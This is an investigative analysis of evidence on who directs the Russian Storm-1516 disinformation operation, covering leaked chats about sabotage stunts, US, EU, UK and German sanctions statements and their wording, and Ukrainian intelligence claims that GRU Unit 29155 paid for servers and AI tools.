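Most of the available messages between Bernays and Zakharova are about sabotage designed to attract press coverage. In one, he described an operation called "Green Synagogues", in which hired men threw green paint at synagogues and the Holocaust museum in Paris in May 2025. He wrote that the aim was to discredit the French authorities. In another, he told her that the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle was "writing about us" and sent her its article about vandals who had filled car exhausts with foam and left stickers reading "Be greener!" to incriminate the Green Party.

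The chats are therefore good evidence that Bernays was involved in sabotage, or at least wanted credit for it. His connection to the GRU is inferred in several steps. The Dossier Center, an investigative group founded by the exiled businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had reported that GRU agents organised a similar stunt in 2023, when blue Stars of David appeared on buildings in Paris. Its source was in the Presidential Administration. It also reported that GRU officers under Denis Smolyaninov had organised other operations of this kind. Press reports later identified Smolyaninov as the head of a department in the SSD, the GRU body that absorbed Unit 29155. Because Bernays handled the same kind of work, the Gnida Project considers it "highly likely" that he is connected to the GRU.

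This argument relies on resemblance, and part of it depends on one anonymous source. There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that Russian intelligence directed the operation Bernays described to Zakharova. A Serbian court convicted three men over the severed pig heads that a team left outside mosques in Paris in September 2025, and found that "structures of the intelligence service of the Russian Federation" had directed them. The verdicts also cover the operation Bernays described, the green paint on the synagogues. The quoted wording doesn't identify the service.

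He could still have been a contractor. The leaked report on the pig heads, which Khodorkovsky translated in *Who Put Pig Heads Outside Paris Mosques?*, describes a team of six who bought their supplies through intermediaries and knew nothing about a second team in the city. An intelligence service might well separate its teams this way, but the report names neither an author nor an agency, and Khodorkovsky attributes it to the SDA. The SDA's people also had some involvement in sabotage. dekoder's *„Nuklearpsychose erzeugen“* (2026), a German summary of an investigation by The Insider, reports that Doppelganger's staff ran training camps that prepared people for provocations in Western Europe, as well as spreading false stories.

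### The plan for a conference in Norway

Bernays also sent a specification for a disinformation campaign against the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations conference that took place in Lillestrøm, near Oslo, from 23 to 27 June. Russia had bid to host it and lost. The campaign was supposed to "provoke a political scandal" and damage Norway's reputation as the organiser. One idea was to claim that the forum would exclude delegates from developing countries because of the risk of illegal migration. Another was to claim that Lillestrøm couldn't accommodate all the visitors.

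In June 2025 Storm-1516 targeted the same conference with a different false story, about an environmental disaster in a river near the venue. Few propagandists would choose an obscure conference on internet governance without being asked to, so I think coincidence is unlikely.

This is the closest thing in the leak to an instruction followed by matching work. But the Gnida Project does not give the date of the specification or say who was supposed to carry it out. The operators may have received it and replaced its ideas with a better one. Or two teams may have been working towards the same goal, and Storm-1516's never saw the specification.

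The Gnida Project writes that if Bernays does work with the GRU, the specification is further confirmation that Storm-1516 coordinates with the service. It describes the GRU's exact role as "not entirely clear" and does not claim that the GRU gave the orders.

### How other outlets read the files

| | Who made the two false stories | Who "Bernays" is |
|---|---|---|
| Gnida Project | Storm-1516 | Probably connected to the GRU |
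| Laine and colleagues | Left open | Unidentified |
| JAMnews, on FIP's findings | The SDA (Marseille story only) | Unidentified |
| RFE/RL | The SDA (Dubai story only) | Not mentioned |
| Blau | The SDA | Not mentioned |

The other outlets confirm most of the links found in the documents but not the conclusions drawn from them. Laine and colleagues describe the two reports, the identification of Zakharova and the messages about sabotage, but do not mention Storm-1516 or the GRU. They also warn that many of the files have no clear author and could have come from the SDA, the Presidential Administration or somebody else.

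Blau and RFE/RL attribute stories to the SDA that the Gnida Project attributes to Storm-1516. Both attributions could be right if SDA staff worked on Storm-1516's campaigns. More likely, the journalists named the SDA because the files came from a system its employees used. The files' origin is weak evidence that the SDA wrote the stories if other organisations also used the system. Baker and Bengani broadly support the description of Zakharova as a manager, and call the SDA a "central node" involved in both false flag operations and planted stories.

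FIP drew the strongest conclusion, that a single centre, the Presidential Administration, coordinates the campaigns against Armenia. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation had publicly blamed the GRU for Storm-1516 a month before the leak. It then relayed the finding that administration officials oversaw the SDA's work, as Ukrinform reported in *Investigators publish documents detailing Russia’s hybrid operations in Europe*. The Center's two statements are compatible because the SDA and Storm-1516 are distinct.

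The Insider's October 2026 investigation, *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), used hacked correspondence between the SDA and the administration. It included a folder that SDA staff had prepared for the administration, titled "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group". The folder contained reposts and debunkings of the story about Zelensky's yachts. Lyndell credits Doppelganger with planting the story, which complicates its attribution because Linvill and Warren had traced it through Dougan's DC Weekly in 2023.

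If that is correct, the SDA was involved in one of Storm-1516's most successful stories. But the SDA was reporting to its client, so it had a reason to exaggerate. Gambashidze told the administration that Doppelganger had become the only way to influence the Western public without being labelled Russian propaganda, and dekoder notes that it is unclear how much of this was self-promotion. The same folder contained reports on the Stars of David graffiti. If the Dossier Center's source is right, GRU agents organised that operation. The SDA's known part was to publicise it. According to EU DisinfoLab, VIGINUM found more than a thousand bots from Doppelganger's network spreading the photographs. SDA staff may have filed the yacht story for a similar reason, because they had helped to spread something that others had made.

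### Three readings of who is in charge

On one reading, the GRU runs Storm-1516 and reports on it to the Presidential Administration. The GRU would come up with the ideas, results would go to Zakharova after each campaign, and the administration would not need to handle the network's money. FIP's version of the Armenian message, the two reports and Khoroshenky's payments to Dougan all fit this reading well. The conference plan fits less well, because a service that chose its own stories would not need to show an official a list of ideas in advance, although it might do so to avoid interfering with other Russian operations. This reading is also correct only if Bernays, or whoever else supplied the reports, was working for the GRU.

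The second possibility is that the administration sets the aims and the GRU carries them out. In that case there should be orders, changes and refusals from Zakharova or Kiriyenko before campaigns begin. The Gnida Project leans towards a similar explanation for the sabotage, which it thinks the GRU cleared with Zakharova through Bernays. The message about waiting for Kiriyenko confirms that the administration had an approval procedure, but it doesn't specify the applications. A leaked strategy paper created in May 2023, three months before Storm-1516's first known story, proposed "abandoning overtly pro-Russian messages" and striking at Western audiences on the platforms they use. That description fits Storm-1516, but it also fits Doppelganger, which was already running. No published message shows Zakharova ordering, altering or stopping a Storm-1516 story.

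Alternatively, several bodies may share the same contractors, with none of them in charge of everything. In that case, more than one organisation would probably claim the same success, and investigators would name different sponsors depending on whose files they had read. Both have happened. The yacht story ran on a site whose owner was taking money from the CGE and Khoroshenky, and it ended up in the SDA's folder. CORRECTIV traced Doppelganger to the Defence Ministry, while the US Justice Department tied it to Kiriyenko. People have also moved between sponsors. Forbidden Stories' *Sixty Russian agents identified* describes how Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service took over Prigozhin's propaganda network after his death. At least 17 of the agents identified in the report had worked for Prigozhin.

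This third reading is hard to test because almost any document would fit it. It explains how the stories spread better than how they were chosen, since an influencer can work for three clients at once, but someone still has to commission each story.

I find a mixture of the first two readings most plausible, with shared contractors doing much of the distribution, but the leak is weak evidence of how much of each is true. Screenshots from an official's account will make that official look central, just as Dougan's files make Khoroshenky look central. The two sets of evidence also cover different years. Khoroshenky's known payments date from 2022 to 2024, whereas the reports on Pashinyan and Zelensky and the plan for the Norwegian conference all concern the middle of 2025. The administration may have been involved from the beginning, or it may have taken a closer interest only after Dougan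 stopped running the operation's websites.

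## What governments have said

Intelligence services can intercept messages and trace payments, so governments may know things about Storm-1516 that researchers and hackers can't find out. American, French, British, German and EU officials have commented publicly on the operation or people close to it. Their wording varies a lot, and several wrote more cautiously about the GRU than the journalists who reported their statements.

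### The American election videos

On 25 October 2024, eleven days before the US presidential election, ODNI, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint statement about a video of someone tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania (ODNI 2024). They assessed that "Russian actors manufactured and amplified" the video, based on information available to the intelligence agencies and on earlier videos and other activities by Russian influence actors. The Washington Times (2024) pointed out that the agencies had not identified the Russians responsible.

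A week later, on 1 November, the same agencies used almost the same words about the video of Haitians supposedly voting illegally in Georgia, but this time they blamed "Russian influence actors" (ODNI, 2024).

Both statements attribute the activity to Russia but name neither Storm-1516 nor an intelligence service. The agencies published no evidence, and outside researchers were also drawing one of the two comparisons they relied on, the similarity to earlier Russian videos. The EU later linked the Georgia video to Storm-1516. In July 2025 it sanctioned Simeon Boikov, the Australian in the Sydney consulate, partly for paying an American influencer to post what the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* (2025) calls "a Storm-1516 fabricated video".

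### The Treasury's sanctions on the CGE

The US government made its boldest claim about the GRU on 31 December 2024, when it sanctioned the CGE and Korovin. In its announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the U.S. Department of the Treasury wrote that CGE staff had used AI tools to produce disinformation "at the direction of, and with financial support from, the GRU", and had distributed it through websites that imitated real news outlets.

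According to the Treasury, the GRU helped pay for an AI server, the rent of the apartment that housed it, and a network of at least 100 websites. Korovin coordinated the payments. Since at least 2024, a "GRU officer and CGE affiliate" had also directed Korovin and his staff to carry out influence operations against the American election. Officials did not name the officer or the officer's unit, but the description of the officer fits Khoroshenky, and their description of the unit as handling sabotage, political interference and cyberwarfare fits Unit 29155.

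The Treasury therefore claimed both funding and direction, the fourth and fifth steps of the ladder. No other government has made both claims so plainly. But the Treasury was describing the CGE's work on one election and did not mention Storm-1516. It also published no receipts or messages.

In announcing the sanctions, the US Treasury said the CGE had manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate. This was probably the video accusing Tim Walz of sexual assault, which Microsoft had linked to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence. If so, the US government has accused the CGE of making one of the operation's best-known stories. It has not clearly accused the GRU of ordering that story, because Treasury named only the CGE when describing the video, but the GRU officer's orders for "various influence operations" may have included it.

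The Treasury said the GRU had also given money to "a network of U.S.-based facilitators". In its May 2026 analysis, gnidaproject took this to mean "almost certainly" Dougan. He is the obvious candidate because he ran the AI server, but he lives in Moscow. The officials may have written "U.S.-based" when they meant "American". If not, the GRU was also paying people in the United States whom the Treasury did not name.

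### France and the EU in the first half of 2025

In its May 2025 study, the main French statement, VIGINUM named Storm-1516 and Dougan with confidence but called the GRU's role only potential. *Taming the Problem Bear*, a heise online article on how Germany reached its own attribution, mentions that a classified version of the study apparently exists. French officials may therefore know more about the GRU than they have published.

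The EU sanctioned the CGE on 15 July 2025 but hedged its stated reasons. It wrote that the CGE is "accused of orchestrating" disinformation campaigns, that the CGE and Korovin are "reportedly" involved in making deepfakes, and that the CGE is "alleged to have worked closely with" the GRU and to have received money from it.

The same decision also sanctioned Aleksey Shavrov, whom the Council describes as a GRU officer running influence campaigns in the Czech Republic and other EU countries. The Council says, without a "reportedly", that Shavrov "instructed" an associate to place articles in European media and paid for the work. This concerns a different operation, but it suggests that the Council probably hedged the CGE entry deliberately, because it was less sure of those facts.

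The Council did name Storm-1516 in three other entries in July, which listed Boikov, the Foundation to Battle Injustice and the BRICS Journalist Association for spreading the operation's stories. It connected the two organizations to Prigozhin. The decision also mentions the GRU, but never in the same entry as Storm-1516.

### One week in December 2025

Three more statements followed between 9 and 15 December 2025, first from Britain, then from Germany and the EU.

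Britain sanctioned the CGE and Dugin on 9 December. The UK government's *New UK action against foreign information warfare* (2025) describes the CGE as "linked to the Russian Intelligence Services" and states that it "has coordinated support for" Storm-1516. This is direct about the CGE's role in Storm-1516 but much vaguer about its ties to the Russian state. Russia has several intelligence services, and "linked" could mean anything from a contract to a shared office. The document does name the GRU elsewhere, where it notes that Estonia considers another Russian foundation a GRU front.

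German officials warned voters about Storm-1516 on 21 February, two days before the election, and called the operation Russian, as reported in Firstpost's *‘Storm-1516’* (2025). On 12 December, Germany summoned the Russian ambassador, Sergei Nechayev. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Martin Giese, went further that month, accusing Russia of interfering in the election through Storm-1516 and of a cyberattack on German air traffic control in August 2024.

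According to Khera (2025), in *Germany Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Air Safety, Election Interference*, Giese said of the hacking that the GRU "bears responsibility for this attack". But he said that Russia had "sought to influence and destabilize" the election through Storm-1516. Ukrinform's *German MFA summons Russian ambassador over national security threat* reports that he then said there was credible information that the CGE and an organisation called the Two-Headed Eagle Movement were behind the campaign, and that the GRU supported them.

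"Supported" is a loose word, and Giese's wording reaches about the fourth step of the ladder. Germany has linked another culprit to the GRU without an intermediary. The German government's *Attribuierung einer russischen Cyberkampagne* (2024) blamed the hacking group APT28 for an attack on the Social Democratic Party and attributed the group itself to the GRU.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* (2025) reports a stronger claim from Giese, that investigators believed the GRU had itself tried to influence the election. All these accounts translate or paraphrase spoken German, so the difference may come from the reporters. Khera also wrote of a "GRU-supported Moscow think tank", which makes Ukrinform's version more likely to be close to what Giese said.

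In a separate briefing the same day, German officials who asked not to be named revealed a little about their evidence. CORRECTIV (2025) and other newsrooms had traced the German stories mostly through websites and accounts. According to Insurance Journal's *Germany Summons Russian Envoy Over Surge in Cyberattacks* (2025), the officials had tracked financial transactions and communications, and "in some cases there were direct links to the GRU". They had investigated ten cases between July 2024 and July 2025, including claims that Friedrich Merz, now chancellor, had been treated for psychological problems and had shot baby polar bears in Canada.

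This is more than any other government has disclosed about how it reached its conclusion. Payments and messages are the right kind of evidence for the higher steps of the ladder. But ten cases are a small part of the operation, since VIGINUM had already counted 77 by March 2025. The phrase "in some cases" also suggests that the officials had not found a direct link in all ten. They did not say whether a direct link meant an order, a payment or a conversation.

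Three days later the EU sanctioned Dougan. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) describes him as "publicly accused" of running CopyCop and "supporting Storm-1516 activities". It adds that reports from Western authorities and independent investigators link his activities to the GRU and the CGE, "suggesting he receives Russian support and direction".

This was the first EU listing to name Dougan, Storm-1516, the CGE and the GRU in one entry. The entry mentions direction but leaves open whether it came from the GRU, the CGE or both. The Council was describing what others had reported and did not claim to have established the link itself.

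The Council also sanctioned three officers of Unit 29155 that day for cyberattacks on Ukraine. It stated as fact that they belonged to the unit but did not mention Storm-1516. It had sanctioned the unit itself a year earlier for its role in assassinations and destabilisation abroad, according to Agence Europe's *Hybrid threats*. The EU did not list Khoroshenky in July or December 2025. That is a little surprising if European services are confident of his identity, though they may have preferred not to draw attention to what they know about him.

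### Official statements in 2026

On 11 May 2026, about two weeks after Bloomberg's report on the GRU, the British government sanctioned 56 more people and organisations, including 49 employees of the SDA. The government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* says that the SDA was "tasked and funded directly by the Russian state", and that the Presidential Administration had almost certainly tasked some of the SDA's campaigns.

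The British did not change their description of the CGE, which they still said was "linked to the Russian intelligence services" and coordinated support for Storm-1516. They may simply have copied the old paragraph into the new document. But they could easily have named the GRU there and didn't, even though the document is quite precise about who gives the SDA its tasks.

The EU has also sanctioned more Russian propagandists since December 2025. *Russian hybrid threats*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), announces sanctions on six television presenters and performers. Politis' *EU Imposes New Sanctions Over Russian Hybrid Threats and Disinformation* reports a later round against the website Euromore and the foundation that Estonia calls a GRU front. Neither round added anything about Storm-1516.

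### What counts as proof

Officials did not have to convince a court before making any of these statements. Sanctions are administrative measures that a government can impose without a trial.

In the United States, OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, decides whom to sanction and must determine that each person or organisation meets at least one legal criterion. The main criterion connecting the CGE to the GRU is very broad. According to OFAC's notice (2025), it covers an organisation that the GRU owns or controls, but also one that has "acted or purported to act for or on behalf of" the GRU, even indirectly. A think tank that had done a single job for the GRU would qualify, and on a literal reading so would one that had only claimed to. The words "owned or controlled by" in the notice are therefore not a finding that the GRU controls the CGE, let alone Storm-1516. OFAC listed Korovin for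 leading the CGE and for complicity in election interference, not as an agent of the GRU.

The British test is lower still in one respect, because suspicion can be enough. OFSI's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2025), which gives the legal grounds for the British listings of 9 December, states in several entries that the minister has "reasonable grounds to suspect" the organisation. The CGE is listed on the ground that it has helped to destabilise Ukraine, a test officials could have met without knowing anything about the GRU.

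The EU can put people on its sanctions list for supporting or benefiting from actions attributable to the Russian government. EU judges can annul a listing that lacks a sufficiently solid factual basis, but they would examine the evidence only if Dougan or the CGE sued.

A diplomatic protest does not have to meet any legal standard of proof. Germany's domestic and foreign intelligence services assess who is responsible through an internal procedure, and a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing, but nobody outside the government checks the result. Giese said the ambassador had surely understood the accusation without needing lengthy evidence.

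Officials may have had far more evidence than the low legal standard required, such as bank records for every payment the Treasury described, or they may have had barely enough. An outsider can't tell which from the listing.

Giese told reporters that Germany had "absolutely solid proof" but could not go into detail without discussing the work of its intelligence services. This explanation is convenient but also reasonable. If Germany published a message from a GRU officer, the officer would learn which phone or account it could read and stop using it. Publishing a payment record could expose a source at a bank. Officials sometimes avoid this problem by showing documents to a journalist, as a European service did with Belton.

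Governments have another reason to keep quiet about individual stories. Most fakes attract almost no attention, and an official warning can make them widely known. According to heise online, German authorities recognised the false abuse story about Robert Habeck soon after it appeared on X, but did not specifically warn the public about it at first.

Britain noted that some of its analysis came from open sources and that "information may exist that contradicts, alters or strengthens" its conclusions. Some of what it published may therefore rest on research that was already public.

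### How far the governments confirm one another

The agreement between the US, Germany, Britain and the EU is stronger evidence that the GRU, or at least some Russian service, is behind the CGE if they got their information independently. If one service obtained Korovin's files and passed them to its allies, each ally could make a separate accusation from the same files. An error in the original material, such as a wrong identification of Khoroshenky, would appear in every statement.

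There are signs that governments shared information. The Treasury's account of the CGE, Korovin, the AI server and the GRU officer closely resembles what Belton had published ten weeks earlier from a European service's documents. American officials may have seen the same documents or had their own intercepts. In its reasons for listing Dougan, the EU openly relies on reports by Western authorities, presumably including the Treasury's. When heise online asked the German interior ministry about its cooperation with the French, the ministry said only that it was "in close exchange" with international partners.

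The EU listing of Dougan therefore adds very little independent evidence about the GRU. Counting it alongside the reports it relies on would mean counting some evidence twice.

The German attribution is more likely to contain new information. German officials investigated cases up to July 2025, but Belton's documents end in August 2024 and so can't be the source for most of that period. Giese also named the Two-Headed Eagle Movement, which the American, British and EU statements on the CGE do not mention. And the Germans went public half a year later than VIGINUM, which would be odd if they were only repeating the French conclusion. The delay could also be ordinary bureaucracy, since heise online describes German agencies sharing information case by case.

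VIGINUM's analysts started from the Post's report but would not confirm that Khoroshenky or his unit was directly involved. This suggests that European officials do not automatically adopt each other's conclusions. Analysts who work from shared material can still add something by testing it against what they already know or by refusing to endorse it.

Any political motives behind Germany's accusation are hard to weigh. The government made it while preparing to expand the powers of its intelligence services, and three days before talks in Berlin about a ceasefire in Ukraine. Both circumstances gave it a reason to publicise Russian interference, but blaming Russia would have been enough for that, so it had no obvious political reason to name the GRU.

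### Statements about the CGE, Dougan and Storm-1516

The table separates what each government said about the operation from what it said about people and organisations connected to it. The last column gives the highest step of the ladder that the government's wording reaches.

| Date | Government | Accused | Storm-1516 by name? | The GRU's role | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October and 1 November 2024 | US | "Russian actors" | No | None given | Russian |
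| 31 December 2024 | US | CGE, Korovin | No | Paid and directed them | Direction, of the CGE |
| May 2025 | France | Dougan and others | Yes | "Potential" | Named people |
| 15 July 2025 | EU | CGE | No | "Alleged" partner and funder | Funding, as an allegation |
| 15 July 2025 | EU | Boikov and two groups | Yes | None given | Named people |
| 9 December 2025 and 11 May 2026 | UK | CGE | Yes | Not named | Named organisation |
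| 12 December 2025 | Germany | CGE, Two-Headed Eagle Movement | Yes | Supports them | Funding or other support |
| 15 December 2025 | EU | Dougan | Yes | Reported by others | Direction, as a suggestion |

None of these governments has said that the GRU controls all of Storm-1516. The Treasury made the clearest claim of GRU direction but did not name the operation, while Germany, which made the clearest claim about the operation, described the GRU as supporting other organisations. Because both governments accuse the CGE, it may be correct to infer from their claims together that the GRU directs Storm-1516, but neither government has published that inference.

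Journalists began to combine the government statements almost at once. In January 2025 CORRECTIV wrote that the US government had already sanctioned some of the people allegedly responsible for Storm-1516's interference, although the Treasury had sanctioned them over the CGE. In November 2026 Hock wrote that the EU had imposed sanctions on "several individuals responsible for the campaign", including Dougan, although the Council had accused him of supporting it.

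Press reports, and sometimes officials, dropped hedges in the same way. In July 2025 the EU's legal text described the CGE as "accused of orchestrating" disinformation, but the EEAS press release called it "responsible for orchestrating" it. In December the Kyiv Post's *Europe Targets Kremlin Disinformation, Cyber Networks in New Sanctions Push* reported the EU's view that Dougan was taking part in pro-Kremlin operations, but left out the words "publicly accused".

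The German statement doesn't describe Storm-1516 as a hacking group, but some reports did because Giese presented the hacking and the disinformation together. The GRU runs APT28, the group that Germany blamed for the air traffic control attack. Khera's report opens with "hacker groups run by" the GRU and applies the phrase to both cases. Komersant's *Germany accuses Russia of interfering in elections and cyberattacks on airports* calls Storm-1516 a "GRU-affiliated hacker group".

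### Russia's answer

The Russian embassy in Berlin rejected the German accusations on the day Giese made them, calling them "baseless, unfounded and absurd". TASS's *Russian ambassador rejects German accusations of state involvement in cyberattack on DFS* (2025) carries a longer version of the statement, in which the embassy accuses Germany of stirring up anti-Russian sentiment and destroying relations between the two countries.

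The ambassador's denial is too broad to be informative. He rejected any state involvement in the two cases and in the activities of hacker groups in general, which would include APT28, whose connection to the GRU is about as well established as anything in this field. He did not address the CGE, Dougan or the payments in the embassy's statement. The embassy also wrote that German diplomats had described both groups as "controlled by" Russian state agencies, in particular the GRU. If that is accurate, the diplomats made a stronger claim to the ambassador than Giese made in public. It is equally possible that the embassy merged the two accusations, as the journalists did.

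According to The Ukrainian Week, Russia gave Dougan a medal of the order "For Merit to the Fatherland" in the same month as the EU sanctions. The stated reason was his part in the "information war". The timing makes the medal look like a reply to the sanctions, although the decision to award it may have come first. The award is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Russian state had nothing to do with him. But states also decorate volunteers whose work they like, and the medal does not show whether Dougan had been taking orders from the GRU, another service or nobody.

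## The April 2026 reports of GRU control

In late April 2026, Bloomberg reported that the GRU's Unit 29155 had paid for Storm-1516's servers and AI tools. Its source was Ukrainian intelligence, which has unusual access to Russian secrets but also an obvious interest in implicating Russia. The US Treasury had made a similar claim in 2024 without naming the unit.

### What Bloomberg published

Only subscribers can read Bloomberg's article, so its claims have spread largely through summaries. Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, published one on 29 April. The Ukrainian Week, a magazine in Kyiv, discussed the investigation on 14 June and included some claims that Meduza left out.

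Most of the investigation was about the stories and how they spread. More than 40% of the fakes Bloomberg's reporters collected targeted Ukraine, and another third targeted elections elsewhere. One recent fake imitated a BBC report to claim that someone had seen a stolen Cézanne in Zelensky's office. The operators aimed several dozen items at Hungary before the election that Viktor Orbán lost to Péter Magyar, and more than 25 at Armenia. In the first quarter of 2026, they produced stories at twice the rate of a year earlier.

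An X account called Johnny Midnight, with more than 630,000 followers, had posted almost 60 of the fakes, close to a third of Bloomberg's total. X banned the account after Bloomberg contacted the company, then restored it a week later without comment. Its owner is unknown, which leaves a serious gap in outsiders' knowledge of the network, because the owner presumably gets the stories from someone closer to the people who make them.

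Bloomberg's claims about sponsorship came from several sources. According to Meduza, Western officials believe the GRU backs Storm-1516. Two European intelligence officials told Bloomberg that Kiriyenko, of the Presidential Administration, directs Russia's whole information war against the West. Ukrainian intelligence supplied the details about Unit 29155. Bloomberg's reporters also thought the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights group from Prigozhin's old network, might be producing the content.

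In this account, the GRU pays for the equipment, another organisation may write the stories, and a Kremlin official is in charge of the wider campaign. This does not amount to one service controlling the whole operation. Bloomberg also seems to have considered the matter open, since it introduced its 5 May video, *What Is Storm-1516?* (2026), by asking how far the group's connections to the Russian government go.

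### Who in Ukraine made the claims

The Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD), part of Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, is the other body credited with the April attribution, but its role is harder to establish. Meduza and The Ukrainian Week credit the claims about the unit to Ukrainian intelligence and don't mention the CCD, which is not an intelligence service.

On 24 April Ukrinform, the Ukrainian state news agency, reported a CCD warning that Russia had turned deepfakes into a "full-fledged cognitive warfare tool". Ukrinform's summary doesn't mention Storm-1516 or the GRU. If the CCD separately accused the GRU in April, it may have been passing on what an intelligence service had told Bloomberg, much as it later relayed journalists' findings about the SDA. Unless the CCD did its own research, it is not a second source for the attribution.

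"Ukrainian intelligence" is also vague. It could mean the military intelligence directorate (HUR) or the separate foreign intelligence service, and journalists sometimes use it for the domestic security service (SBU). HUR is the GRU's direct opponent and would be the most likely to know its officers and budgets, but neither summary specifies which service spoke to Bloomberg.

Neither summary mentions documents. The Ukrainian Week refers to "research by Ukrainian intelligence", which could mean a written report or a conversation with an official. By contrast, Belton told her readers how many documents she had reviewed and which years they covered, and Bloomberg's reporters later described how they had tested the leaked SDA files. The evidence behind the Ukrainian claims is not public.

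Even the exact wording is uncertain, because the two summaries differ.

| | Meduza | The Ukrainian Week |
|---|---|---|
| What Unit 29155 paid for | Servers, and AI tools for making fake news | Servers, and AI tools for making videos |
| What Khoroshenky did | Coordinates Storm-1516 | Handled coordination between Storm-1516 and Ember Bear, a hacking group |
| Dougan | Supports the network, in the EU's view | Supported the network |
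| Western officials' view | The GRU backs the network | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's video count | Not mentioned | More than 1,000 in three months |

Meduza's journalists wrote their summary of Bloomberg's reporting in Russian, and an AI model translated it into English before an editor reviewed it. Verbs in the English version, such as "coordinates", may not match Bloomberg's wording because they have been translated twice.

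The Ukrainian Week's article makes two mistakes about Doppelganger. It attributes the operation's cloned news sites to "GRU-linked hackers", although the SDA runs Doppelganger, and it treats Ruza Flood, Microsoft's name for Doppelganger, as a separate network. These mistakes suggest that the magazine can be careless about which Russian operations involve GRU hackers, although neither is about Storm-1516.

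### The servers and the AI tools

The claim about servers was only partly new. Belton had already reported that Khoroshenky helped pay for Dougan's AI server in 2024, and the Treasury had said the GRU did. The Ukrainians added the names of the unit and its commander.

It isn't clear which servers they meant. If they meant the server Dougan started up in the summer of 2024, they were repeating or confirming an old story. If they meant the servers behind the fake sites of 2025 and 2026, their claim is much more valuable, because no published receipt covers those sites and other people may have been running them by then.

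The November 2026 hack supports a limited version of the claim. The payments that Khoroshenky documented for Dougan's fake websites would normally have included servers, but Hock describes the CGE as the funder. The UK government also sanctioned the CGE, a think tank, "for funding and directing" Russian influence networks. These accounts fit the Ukrainian claim only if Unit 29155's money passed through the CGE.

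The difference between the two summaries matters for the claim about AI tools. Most of the earlier evidence concerned tools that generate text. Dougan's server produced articles, and Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a switch to open-source language models, which its analysts considered one of several marginal improvements. If the Ukrainians meant text generators, as Meduza's wording allows, their claim adds little to the Treasury's.

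The Ukrainian Week's version, that a GRU unit paid for the video tools, would be new. Proof of this would connect the unit to the operation's most widely shared output, but it would still be evidence of funding, not direction.

Material from the hack has not confirmed the video claim. Bernhard calls an AI program the heart of the campaign, and Dougan wrote that program to mass-produce articles.

The claim that Dougan supported Storm-1516 was the least surprising of those made in April. Meduza attributes it to the EU, not the Ukrainians. Material from the hack supports it well for the earlier years but less well for 2026, and Dougan's involvement is not good evidence of what the GRU did.

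### Who commands Unit 29155

The Ukrainian source says Oleg Kushnir heads the unit. This claim is a useful test of the source because others have also tried to identify the unit's commander. Grey Dynamics still lists Averyanov.

Kushnir may have taken over when Averyanov moved up to lead the SSD. If so, the Ukrainians had newer information than Grey Dynamics, which would suggest that they follow the unit's personnel closely.

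According to gnidaproject, the SSD has absorbed the unit, so Kushnir may run only one department of a bigger organisation, and somebody above him may decide how to spend its money.

The disagreement about the commander does not show whether the unit paid for Storm-1516, because Ukrainian intelligence could have an outdated name for him and still be right about the payments. Dougan's archive is unlikely to settle who the commander was, since an officer working under cover had no reason to tell a foreign contractor.

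### Khoroshenky and the hackers

The Washington Post had already published the claim that Khoroshenky coordinates Storm-1516 in a 2024 report. The new element in April 2026 was Ember Bear, which appears only in The Ukrainian Week's account.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, uses the name Ember Bear for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft calls Cadet Blizzard. In January 2022, a few weeks before the full-scale invasion, the group attacked Ukrainian organisations with WhisperGate, a program that displayed a ransom demand but destroyed the victims' data. Microsoft has also connected the group to Free Civilian, a Telegram channel that published stolen Ukrainian data.

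The FBI, the NSA and CISA attributed these attacks to Unit 29155 in September 2024, in a joint advisory with agencies from allied countries. They described the hackers as junior GRU officers working under the unit's experienced leaders, with help from people outside the GRU, including known criminals. They considered this team separate from the GRU's better-known hacking units. They listed Ember Bear and Cadet Blizzard among companies' names for the activity, but warned that these might not exactly match the governments' own groupings.

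The connection between Ember Bear and Unit 29155 is therefore well supported, but there is much less evidence connecting Ember Bear to Storm-1516. Storm-1516's usual method doesn't need hackers, but they could, for example, steal a genuine letter for the operators to alter or take over a real person's account. The network could also publicise material the hackers stole. A single dated example of any of these would make the claim much easier to test, but neither summary gives one.

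If Khoroshenky coordinates Storm-1516 itself, he may be the person who gives its operators their tasks. If he instead coordinates between the operators and the hackers, he is a go-between for two groups that may each have their own boss. The second role fits less well with Storm-1516 being simply a branch of Unit 29155, because a unit's own teams wouldn't necessarily need a man at a think tank to put them in touch. Microsoft also tracks the hackers and the operators as separate actors, the hackers as Cadet Blizzard and the operators as Neva Flood, although separate groups can still cooperate.

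The hack confirms that Khoroshenky had a working relationship with Dougan, but his best-known message to Dougan, about the laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia, had nothing to do with hacking. Dougan's currency dealings for the GRU, which Lyndell describes, are more relevant to a hacking team's work, since hackers often pay for servers in cryptocurrency, but many other people also use it to hide payments. The published findings from the archive have not confirmed the link to Ember Bear.

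### The unit's earlier disinformation

Unit 29155 ran influence operations before it began hacking, as Brett Leatherman, a senior FBI cyber official, explained in The Cipher Brief's *A Russian Intel Unit’s Journey from Hit Squad to Geek Squad*.

The Insider's *Hidden Bear*, a 2025 investigation that drew on server logs and leaked emails, gives the best account of how the unit's hackers did both. The journalists found the logs on a server that the hackers had left unprotected, according to *GRU Hacker Unit Exposed After Journalists Access Unsecured Server*, a summary by the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi. The hackers had tried to destabilise Ukraine before the invasion and had spent years pretending to be other people.

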